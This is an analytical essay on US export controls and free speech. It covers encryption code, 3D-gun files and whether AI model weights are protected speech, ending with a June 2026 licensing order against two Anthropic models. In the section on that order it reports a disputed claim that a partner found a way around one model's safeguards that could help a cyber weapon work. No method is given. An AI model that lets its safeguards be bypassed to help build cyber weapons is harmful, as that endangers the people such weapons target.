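*Karn* is harder to reconcile with *Bernstein*, because both concerned export licences for encryption source code and the judges reached opposite results. No appeals court decision that still stands resolved the conflict. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its decision, the Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back without deciding whether the old or the relaxed rules were valid, and the appeals court in Washington did not decide the question. The judges in the encryption cases agreed that source code can be speech, but there is no binding answer on whether the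 government may require a licence to publish it.

### Files for printed guns

The State Department took the same approach in 2013 to files for making guns. Cody Wilson, founder of the Texas company Defense Distributed, had designed the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people could 3D-print except for its metal firing pin. He posted the files online on 5 May. Three days later the department told him to remove them because he might have released ITAR-controlled technical data without permission. Wilson complied, but according to Blackman, who later became one of his lawyers, people had already downloaded the design more than 100,000 times.

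Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and a federal district court in Texas ruled that August. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the judge treated the files as speech, as the Second and Sixth Circuits had treated source code. But he found that the ITAR targeted the files' effects on national security, not what they expressed, and that the rules would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. He also thought the State Department's procedures gave the company an adequate way to seek permission, whereas Fletcher had found the Commerce Department's procedures for encryption inadequate.

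A divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, left the ruling in place without deciding the First Amendment question, because it thought temporarily allowing publication would do more lasting harm to national security than temporarily preventing it would do to the company. The full court refused to rehear the case by nine votes to five, and the Supreme Court declined to take it.

In 2018 the State Department voluntarily agreed in a settlement to let Americans post such files. State attorneys general and gun-control groups went to court to stop it. One judge blocked the settlement, but people had already downloaded the files thousands of times. Blackman argues that this shows that trying to censor the internet is futile. Supporters of the futility reading make a similar argument about encryption. The downloads show that an order could not recover the files, but not how many people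 used them or how many others the legal risk discouraged.

### The Third Circuit's test of 2026

New Jersey used a criminal law instead of a licence. In November 2018 the state made it a crime to distribute digital instructions for printing guns to anyone in New Jersey who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law. The parties spent years arguing over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. A New Jersey district court dismissed it in 2023, and the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers the state, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026.

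Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, agreed that code can be speech but refused to presume it. Someone who claims protection must first show that the law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. Code that is purely functional, with no expressive purpose or use, is outside the First Amendment. Courts should look at the following:

- what kind of code it is, for example source code or object code;
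- how people use it;
- who is communicating, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether the code performs a function, expresses an idea or does both;
- what the code communicates, if anything.

Krause argued that a broader rule would protect too much. Robbing a bank may teach someone how to rob a bank, but it is still robbery. Likewise, someone who writes ransomware is subject to the law even if other programmers could learn from the code. She rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music because performing a score is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She thought aeronautical charts were a closer comparison. Courts have treated these as products, more like a compass than a book, although they contain information.

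The company failed this test partly because of how it wrote its complaint. It listed many kinds of files, from plain-text notes on gun laws to technical formats for physical parts, but did not explain which ones the New Jersey law prohibited. It also asserted, without enough supporting detail, that every file had technical, artistic and political value. The company declined the district court's invitation to add facts. Krause therefore did not decide whether files for printed guns are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they were.

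Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of claiming protection for their code, while *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal article, called it a new obstacle. Both descriptions are fair, because the Third Circuit held for the first time that the First Amendment can cover code but also required people who want that protection to prove more at the start. Bernstein would probably still have met that requirement, since he could show that Snuffle was part of an academic and political argument and that it didn't work without an added hash function. A company distributing a finished program to people who only want to run it would have a harder time.

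The ruling also deepened a disagreement among the appeals courts, which Defense Distributed's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to resolve in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026). According to the petition, the Sixth Circuit accepts that source code is speech and considers its function when deciding whether the government may regulate it, while the Third Circuit considers function before deciding whether the First Amendment applies at all. The order matters because the government does not have to justify a restriction unless the First Amendment applies.

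Blackman and Flores also claim that the Third Circuit broke with a wider consensus. They cite the Second Circuit in *Corley* and a 2022 decision, *Green v. Department of Justice*, in which the D.C. Circuit said that writing and communicating code counts as speech. This part of their case is weaker because the government had conceded the point in *Green*, and the Second Circuit had already placed some communication through code outside the First Amendment. The Third Circuit's ruling does conflict with the Sixth Circuit, whose reasoning Krause rejected by name. Two weeks after her ruling, a federal district court in Florida found her test persuasive and used it to deny temporary relief in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*.

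The Supreme Court may be less willing to take the case because the company refused to amend its complaint, so the justices would have few facts about what the files contain or how people use them. New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition, but the court asked for a response on 24 September 2026. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). At the start of December, the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

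## Whether model weights would count as protected speech

No American court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The encryption cases established that source code can be speech, but the judges relied heavily on programmers writing and reading it, and nobody writes or reads weights in that way. Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning in *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* extends, and at least one thinks weights deserve more protection than the code that runs them.

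The nearest ruling concerns a chatbot's output. A Florida mother sued Character Technologies after her son killed himself following conversations with one of its chatbots, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. In 2025 a federal district court let the case proceed, saying it was "not prepared" at that stage to treat a language model's output as speech. The parties then settled, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). Lawfare describes a different issue in a challenge to a California law, AB 2013, which is how closely courts should examine rules that make AI companies publish information about their systems. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also led to a lawsuit, but the order restricted access to models whose weights the company was keeping secret anyway.

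### Whether weights convey ideas between people

In early 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and other groups, citing the encryption cases, warned the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that those cases support the opposite conclusion. Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein* protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to each other. To show how weights differ, Rozenshtein printed the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't say what the weights mean, and a real model has billions of them.

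People can learn from weights by running them or taking them apart. But Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who about 25 years ago mocked the idea that a thing is speech because people can learn from it. Kerr wrote that the best way to teach someone how a new padlock works is to hand it over, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If conveying information about itself made a thing speech, the First Amendment would cover everything. Kerr's other example was the bank robbery that Judge Krause later used in the Third Circuit's ruling on gun files.

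Rozenshtein also considers whether weights could count as scientific data, which may be protected even when most readers can't understand it, as with the raw output of a seismograph. He accepts that weights are in a sense a compressed version of their training data. But people mainly use them to make a computer produce answers, and seldom as a description of anything.

Mark and Scher similarly think the First Amendment probably protects training and inference algorithms (the programs that create a model and run it) but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms as text, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses, but nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and builders without giving the lift shafts and fire exits constitutional protection. They admit that the comparison is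 imperfect because a language model's function is to produce language, so a critic could say that its function and its expression are inseparable.

Mark and Scher rely too heavily on *Bernstein* when they compare weights to object code. They write that the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected, but the panel expressed no opinion on it, and the Second Circuit accepted in *Corley* that object code can sometimes be speech between programmers. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether weights are protected speech. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which employs Scher, introduces their paper in Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

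Under the Supreme Court's test, conduct is expressive if the person intends to convey a particular message and people who see it are likely to understand it. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights fail both parts, since an automated process produces them and nobody can read them. But if somebody posted a model's weights to protest against AI regulation, Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment would apply to the protest. The government could still restrict the posting if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and limited no more expression than necessary.

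### What interpretability research changes

Interpretability researchers study how models work inside, and their results weaken the claim that nobody can read model weights. They can record which parts of a network become active as it processes a sentence, change those parts, and watch how the answer changes. They have also found that a tiny model trained to add numbers around a clock face does so by turning each number into an angle and combining the angles, a method nobody programmed into it. Such work requires the weights, which a company's question-and-answer service does not provide. A researcher who publishes weights for this purpose is doing something close to what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle.

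Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein cite the same field for the opposite conclusion. They point out that leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power to begin to understand one medium-sized model. This fairly describes the difficulty in 2024, but it is a weak basis for a constitutional rule, because under that rule weights would gain protection as the science improved.

Kerr's padlock example is a better answer to the interpretability argument. Biologists can learn a great deal from a virus sample, but the person who sent it hasn't told them what they learn. Similarly, a developer who publishes weights usually doesn't know what researchers will find in them. Interpretability research shows that weights contain information, which is not quite the same as one person communicating an idea to another.

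The Third Circuit's 2026 approach would let a court consider these differences, because it depends on who is sharing the code, with whom, and how they use it. A university group that releases a small model with a paper, so that others can check its account of how the model works, would have a respectable claim. A company that releases a trillion-parameter model for customers to run would have a weaker one, even if a few researchers also studied the model.

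### The argument that weights are compiled speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reverses Mark and Scher's ranking. He uses computer science's distinction between algorithms, which are instructions, and the data they work on. Courts have long let governments restrict instructions for things like tax evasion and drug manufacture under intermediate scrutiny, and he puts most AI algorithms in the same group. He considers weights to be data, and says a language model's weights represent a huge collection of human speech.

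| | Algorithms | Weights of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and Scher | Probably protected, because people write them for other people to read | Probably unprotected, because they instruct a machine |
| Paradis | Usually instructions, so intermediate scrutiny | Pure speech, so strict scrutiny |

Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 social media case in which the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. AI developers likewise choose what goes into their training data and how much each part counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC. Paradis adds that the Chinese government audits training data and answers because it wants models to express approved ideas, and that these audits would make little sense if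 weights carried no point of view.

He also has a good reply to the objection that weights aren't speech because people can't read them. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, but the government can't censor a song just because it is on a disc. Music doesn't need a literal meaning to count as speech, so the fact that people can't read weights isn't enough on its own to exclude them.

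The comparison with a disc works less well for the rest of his argument. A player reproduces the song the musicians recorded, whereas a model will write a speech for either side of a debate, including speeches that nobody in its training data gave. Paradis concedes that models abstract from their sources far more than ordinary compression does, but doubts that this matters under existing law. It probably does matter, because users in *NetChoice* saw the curated collection, while people who download weights never see the curated text and mostly want a machine that works.

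His argument also applies only to language models. He assumes that a model trained on protein structures or the game of Go would have no more protection than other scientific data. This distinction is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which may use the same weights to write essays, design proteins and operate a computer. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also discuss whether to treat weights as functional or expressive in *Securing the Weights*. Since one file can serve both purposes, a court would do better to ask which use a particular rule restricts than to classify weights once and for all.

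### The right to receive a model's answers

Another argument for protection is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that this right protects a chatbot's answers even if they have no human speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1959 it threw out a bookseller's conviction under an ordinance that made him liable for the contents of every book he stocked. Booksellers facing that risk would stock fewer books, and the public would have less to read. Barthold thinks rules on AI companies have the same effect. He adds that the companies exercise editorial control when they select training data and set limits on what a model may write.

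Salib (2024) disagrees in *AI outputs are not protected speech*. He argues that the outputs are nobody's speech, because developers build systems that can produce almost any statement, including ones that neither they nor their users have thought of or would endorse. But the First Amendment gives weaker protection to the tools people use to speak, and he thinks that protection applies here. Mark and Scher take a position between these two views. They expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, but not to give the model rights of its own.

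Barthold's argument concerns outputs. To extend it to weights, someone would have to show that a rule against publishing them substantially restricts what people can read or write. Rozenshtein accepts that this could happen, because the government couldn't justify banning a video game merely by pointing out that its object code isn't speech. But he notes that most people use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over the internet and never need the weights.

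That reply is weaker now than it was in 2024 because so many people use open-weight models. A company that hosts an open model needs the weights even if its customers don't, and dissidents may need to run a model on their own machines to keep their questions private. A court would still ask how much access a rule took away. If licensed models and closed-weight services remained available, the loss would be much smaller than under a ban on language models.

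The postcard case protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign material, so it would help an American who wanted to download Moonshot's Kimi K3 more than it would help an American company that wanted to send weights abroad. But an open release makes weights available to both Americans and foreigners. A rule aimed at foreigners would therefore also keep the weights from Americans, unless the developer could screen who downloads them and stop people from passing copies on.

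### When a licence becomes a prior restraint

If weights aren't speech, the First Amendment's rule against prior restraints doesn't apply, and the government can license their release much as it licenses other risky products. Mark and Scher model this licensing on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids particular material outright, as when the government tried to stop *The New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to allow this in 1971. Under the accepted standard, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In 1979, a judge did block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen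 bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher expect that a scheme to classify AI research would face this standard.

A licensing scheme is an administrative prior restraint, which courts accept more readily if it has enough safeguards. Mark and Scher list the three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, along with clear standards for granting or refusing a licence. The government needs fewer safeguards when a permit system, such as one for large gatherings in a park, has nothing to do with what people say. The Supreme Court has still required standards that a judge can use to review the decision, because an official with complete discretion can find a neutral reason to refuse someone they dislike.

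The question came up in practice in June 2026, with a government order to Anthropic. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic! Satanologist stress-tests the First Amendment!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint or a licensing system, because it made the company obtain approval before offering an expressive product to everyone. It also objected that the government had not told the public which threat or statute it was relying on. That objection is reasonable whether or not weights are speech. But the order concerned who could use a service, and a court could strike it down on that ground without deciding anything about publishing weights.

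### A licence above 10²⁶ operations

Suppose Congress required a licence from BIS before anyone published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, one of the thresholds in China's draft list. Assume that it chose between two versions:

- **The broad version.** Officials may refuse a licence whenever they think release would harm national security or foreign policy, much as they could with encryption.
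- **The narrow version.** The threshold only determines which models need testing. Officials may refuse only if they can show that release would give substantial new help to someone trying to cause mass casualties. They have 30 days to decide, and must go to court to keep a refusal in force.

How well does the threshold pick out dangerous models? A common estimate of the computing needed for the main stage of training is

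operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Some models use all their parameters for each token. Others contain many specialised parts and use only a few at a time. The following figures are for imaginary models with a trillion parameters each.

| Parameters used per token | Training data | Operations | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
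| 1 trillion | 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 32 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | No |

The first two models differ only in that one was trained on a third more data, and they might be about equally dangerous. The third falls about 35 times below the threshold, although its file is just as large. Later training on particular tasks would add to all these figures. The threshold could also cover a very large model that is useless for weapons and exclude a small one trained by distillation from a larger model.

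Before assessing the licence, a court would have to decide whether the rule targets the content of speech. A count of training operations is content-neutral, since it is the same whether the model was trained on poetry or chemistry papers. The narrow version also depends on what information people can get from the model on subjects such as biological weapons. Mark and Scher think a court might regard that as a rule about content, which would bring strict scrutiny. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would answer that the government is restricting what the weights enable people to do. Their view fits *Corley* better, though grading a model's answers to questions looks a good deal like judging speech.

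**Intermediate scrutiny.** Preventing mass casualties easily counts as an important interest, since courts have accepted interests as modest as highway safety and saving energy. The rule doesn't have to be the least restrictive one available, so a rough threshold doesn't by itself invalidate it. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued this way for SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of very large models either to reasonably rule out certain extreme dangers or to take precautions against them. It also covered models with equivalent abilities that had used less computing, which would have reduced the problem with the third model in the table. The three writers thought the bill would survive intermediate scrutiny, but that a regulator would violate the Constitution by rejecting safety certificates unread or deliberately setting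 standards nobody could meet.

Recent cases under intermediate scrutiny favour the government. Mondaq's *Supreme Court 2025* notes that the court applied this standard in both of that year's free-speech cases on online services and upheld both laws. One law required pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and the other concerned foreign-owned platforms. Neither case involved a licence to publish, so they are more relevant to the level of scrutiny than to the rule against prior restraints.

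The government's case would be weakest on whether the licence requirement works. A court applying intermediate scrutiny can ask for evidence that a rule will materially reduce the harm. Stout reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download on 16 July 2026, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights. If a foreign model offers the same dangerous help, refusing a licence for an American one does little except stop its developer from publishing. Refusal may still delay the harm if the American model is clearly more capable. Judges have usually deferred to officials on such questions when national security is involved, and might do so again.

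**Strict scrutiny** requires a compelling government interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist organisations. The court did not require proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a risk can be compelling before anyone has suffered the harm, though they expect judges to find the risk of AI helping with biological weapons more convincing than the risk of losing control over AI. Their inference is reasonable but stretches *Holder* a little, because the organisations in that case had already killed people, while the government would have to predict what unknown users might do with a model.

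The government would find it harder to show that the rule is narrowly tailored. The broad version would almost certainly fail because it covers harmless models above the threshold and lets officials refuse for vague reasons. The narrow version has a chance, since the Supreme Court has said that narrow tailoring need not be perfect. The developer would propose less restrictive measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or releasing the model first to vetted researchers. The government would have to explain why these would not work for this model. It would need test results comparing the model with what people can already download, not just a general warning about AI.

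| | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| Weights are speech, intermediate scrutiny | Probably invalid, because officials have too much discretion | Probably valid |
| Weights are speech, strict scrutiny | Almost certainly invalid | Depends on the evidence about the particular model |

Whether weights are speech therefore matters most for a badly drafted licence. A carefully drafted one could survive in most cases, even if courts rejected Rozenshtein's argument. Paradis also says that restrictions can sometimes survive strict scrutiny when national security is at stake, and that the government could still act against dangerous uses of AI systems.

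### Drafting the rules as if weights were speech

Because of this uncertainty, Vagle concludes that any licensing regime should be written on the assumption that weights are speech. Export controls are currently the only realistic tool for restricting open-weight models, and they let the government act with few checks. If the government used them and lost in court, it could temporarily have no power over releases, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law. In a passage quoted in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, Vagle also asks, "does the public want to risk the government winning?" A victory would confirm a power that officials could easily abuse.

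This advice is good even if Rozenshtein is right, because clear standards and independent review protect a developer from an official with a grudge whether or not the Constitution protects model weights. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that an administration could use its present powers against a company whose models it considers "too woke" or biased, and would not have to publish its reasons. An unpublished rule also can't give developers clear standards. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described the administration's new framework as a de facto licensing system that had not been released to the public, so it was unclear which models it covered.

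The safeguards would burden the government, which might have to show classified test results to a judge and would need enough expert staff to test a large model within a few weeks. If a film censor misses a deadline, the film can open late or unreviewed, and neither mistake is usually catastrophic. But nobody can recall weights that are released by default because an office is short of staff, and if the licence is refused by default instead, the deadline gives the developer no protection. A workable compromise would be to let a judge extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, after seeing evidence of a specific danger. The court would keep control over the delay, and an overworked agency's failure to respond would not amount to permission.

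## How US export rules have treated model weights since 2025

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It deliberately exempted published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026. Between those two dates, it used a different power to make Anthropic stop offering two models to foreigners, although customers never received the weights. In practice, US export rules have therefore restricted a running service, but they have never restricted weights that anyone can download.

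### How publication takes a file out of the rules

The published exclusion, in section 734.7 of the EAR, works in four steps:

1. The item must be software or technology. Chips and other goods can't qualify, however widely companies sell them. Weights can, because Commerce has classed them as technology.
2. The owner must make the item available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough, as is putting it in a public library.
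3. The item must not fall under an exception. The main ones are for encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun.
4. If it passes these tests, the EAR no longer apply to it. The owner needs no licence and doesn't have to tell BIS, even if the item needed a licence while it was secret.

Meta's first LLaMA release would probably have failed the second step, because Meta chose who received the weights and restricted how they could use them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, is much closer to what the exclusion describes.

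The 1996 rules removed the exclusion for published encryption source code, and the rules of January 2000 required authors who posted it to notify BIS. Since 2021 they have had to e-mail BIS only about non-standard cryptography, which roughly means algorithms that no recognised standards body has adopted, such as a cipher the author designed. Posting model weights requires no such notice, even for a trillion-parameter model.

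Commerce added the exception for gun files in 2020, after the long dispute over Defense Distributed. Like the encryption exception, it covers files because of what a machine can do with them. Commerce could use the same reasoning to write an exception for model weights, but in 2025 it chose not to.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and control number 4E091

BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before the Biden administration left office. Most of the rule concerns chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance, but could also bring large economic and social benefits if held by trusted parties.

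The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). It also applied to weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US rules.

Some models built on published weights were also exempt from the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that a developer could privately train a published model further, using up to 10²⁵ operations or a tenth of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher. For a published model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would have been 3 × 10²⁵. The models in the following examples are hypothetical.

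| Model | Training operations | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, ahead of every open model | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| The same model with its weights published | 5 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Closed, but weaker than the best open model | 2 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Closed and below the threshold | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Published model, trained further in private | 3 × 10²⁶, plus 2 × 10²⁵ | No |

The third row shows how far the Diffusion Rule departed from 1990s policy. In 1996 the President made foreign availability irrelevant to encryption licences, so even hundreds of foreign products could not exempt an American one from control. Under the Diffusion Rule, a single strong open-weight release, even from China, would have automatically exempted every weaker closed model. In January 2025 nobody knew of an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this provision had not yet exempted any closed models.

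Sending controlled weights to any foreign destination required a licence, though an exception covered companies from 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they stored the weights securely. BIS would normally refuse a licence for companies headquartered elsewhere.

The security conditions were demanding. BIS (2025) required data centres to have no windows in the server area and either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, it could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one that answered users' questions. For a trillion-parameter model stored in one byte per parameter, that speed is

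10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second,

or about 2,000 times slower than a one-gigabit line.

None of this prevented a developer from posting the same weights on a public website. The conditions for data centres exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". This exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop foreign governments from stealing a company's secrets, since a company that publishes them has decided to give them up. But if the worry is that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the exemption makes less sense, because publication gives that help to everyone.

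In its explanation of the rule, quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, BIS said the benefits of letting developers publish open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". BIS was judging the models of the time, and the word "currently" left it room to change its mind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats First Amendment protection for code as a real constraint on the agency, but courts have not decided whether that protection extends to weights.

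4E091 also exempted published weights for a second, more ordinary reason. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the EAR generally do not apply to published software and technology. To control published weights, BIS would have had to add a new entry to the list and also withhold this exclusion, as it did for encryption in 1996.

The rule also did not treat using a model to answer a foreign customer's questions as exporting its weights. Under its conditions, approved data centres could let customers query AI models. BIS said it would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. Seventeen months later, Commerce tried to restrict this kind of access.

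### The end of 4E091

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had not yet rescinded the rule, although many accounts date the rescission to this announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found two versions of the press release. One said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and the other said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that the process had only begun and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished.

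BIS sent its first attempt at a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. The government's regulatory agenda had described the rule as rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule and replacing them with something simpler. BIS withdrew the final rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the entry for model weights, in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the agency kept some of the provisions on chips. BIS did not replace 4E091 with a new entry for weights. Developers can usually export software and technology that are covered by the EAR but not named on the Commerce list without a licence, except to embargoed places and to prohibited users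 or uses. They can therefore export most closed weights more freely than the 2025 rule would have allowed, unless BIS tells them otherwise.

Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026. The essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce could not easily have classified Fable and Mythos under a control number because it had rescinded the Diffusion Rule in 2025. By GAO's account, that obstacle was more political than legal. But 4E091 would have been of little use, because it covered transfers of weights and the government wanted to stop foreigners from using the models.

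### The order of 12 June 2026

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or re-exporting its Mythos and Fable models, or transferring them within a foreign country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The requirement applied to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign members of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

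Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for something. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish a proposal or invite comments. It can also keep the letter confidential. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

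The letter cited two legal provisions, and the essay in the Harvard Law Review finds problems with relying on either:

- Section 744.22 of the EAR concerns military-intelligence uses and users from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter covered all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models served.
- A provision of the Export Control Reform Act lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This fits a new AI model better, but it doesn't settle whether letting someone use the model is an export.

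The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of what prompted the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) quotes at length the government's version, given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the method could make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He presented the letter as a reluctant last resort.

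Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow method that revealed a few minor software flaws. The government already knew about them, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, adds that Anthropic described a 90-minute ultimatum that included no technical details and said nobody had genuinely asked for its cooperation. The United States and Britain had reviewed Fable before its release.

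These accounts of the negotiations may describe the same conversation. If officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw a product used by millions of people, they could call its answer a refusal and the company could say it had no real chance to cooperate. The technical disagreement is harder to reconcile, because only one side can be right about whether the method gave attackers something new. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. If so, the government's case is weaker, since an attacker could have switched to another model. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, after the Defense Secretary had labelled it a supply-chain risk, so it had reason to suspect a political motive, though the dispute doesn't prove there was one.

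*Sovereign by necessity?* describes how the government retreated in two stages. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos without a licence. Otherwise, only approved American institutions could have the model. Foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with tighter safeguards. That outcome doesn't show who was right, since Anthropic may have fixed a serious weakness, or both sides may have wanted to end an expensive dispute.

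### The Legion Legaltech lawsuit

The company Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, while the order still applied. It argued that letting someone use a hosted model does not release the model's technology to them. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", a term from a law that protects the exchange of books, films and similar material with foreigners.

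The second argument relies on the protection for informational materials, which limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many American sanctions. Commerce had relied instead on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit. Legion's argument about the meaning of "release" was stronger because it applied to the powers Commerce said it was using.

Once the government had restored foreign access, it could also argue that the dispute was moot, as Bernstein's appeal became moot after the government relaxed its encryption export rules in January 2000. No court appears to have decided whether access to a hosted model is an export, so Commerce could claim again that it is.

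### Whether answering a question is an export

The EAR cover items sent abroad and deemed exports inside the United States, and weights fit both categories fairly easily. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself.

A customer of a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights, architecture or source code. The following table assumes that Commerce requires an export licence for the weights.

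| What happens | What the foreigner receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends weights to a data centre abroad | The model | Yes |
| A foreign engineer in California opens the weights | The model | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer abroad asks the model a question | An answer | Doubtful |
| A developer posts the weights for anyone to download | The model | Probably outside the EAR, under the published exclusion |

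BIS's earlier statements weaken the government's case. In 2016 it said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. It also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, because a provider of computing power is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

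Commerce could reply that distillation turns access to a model into something like a transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though people can reverse-engineer it.

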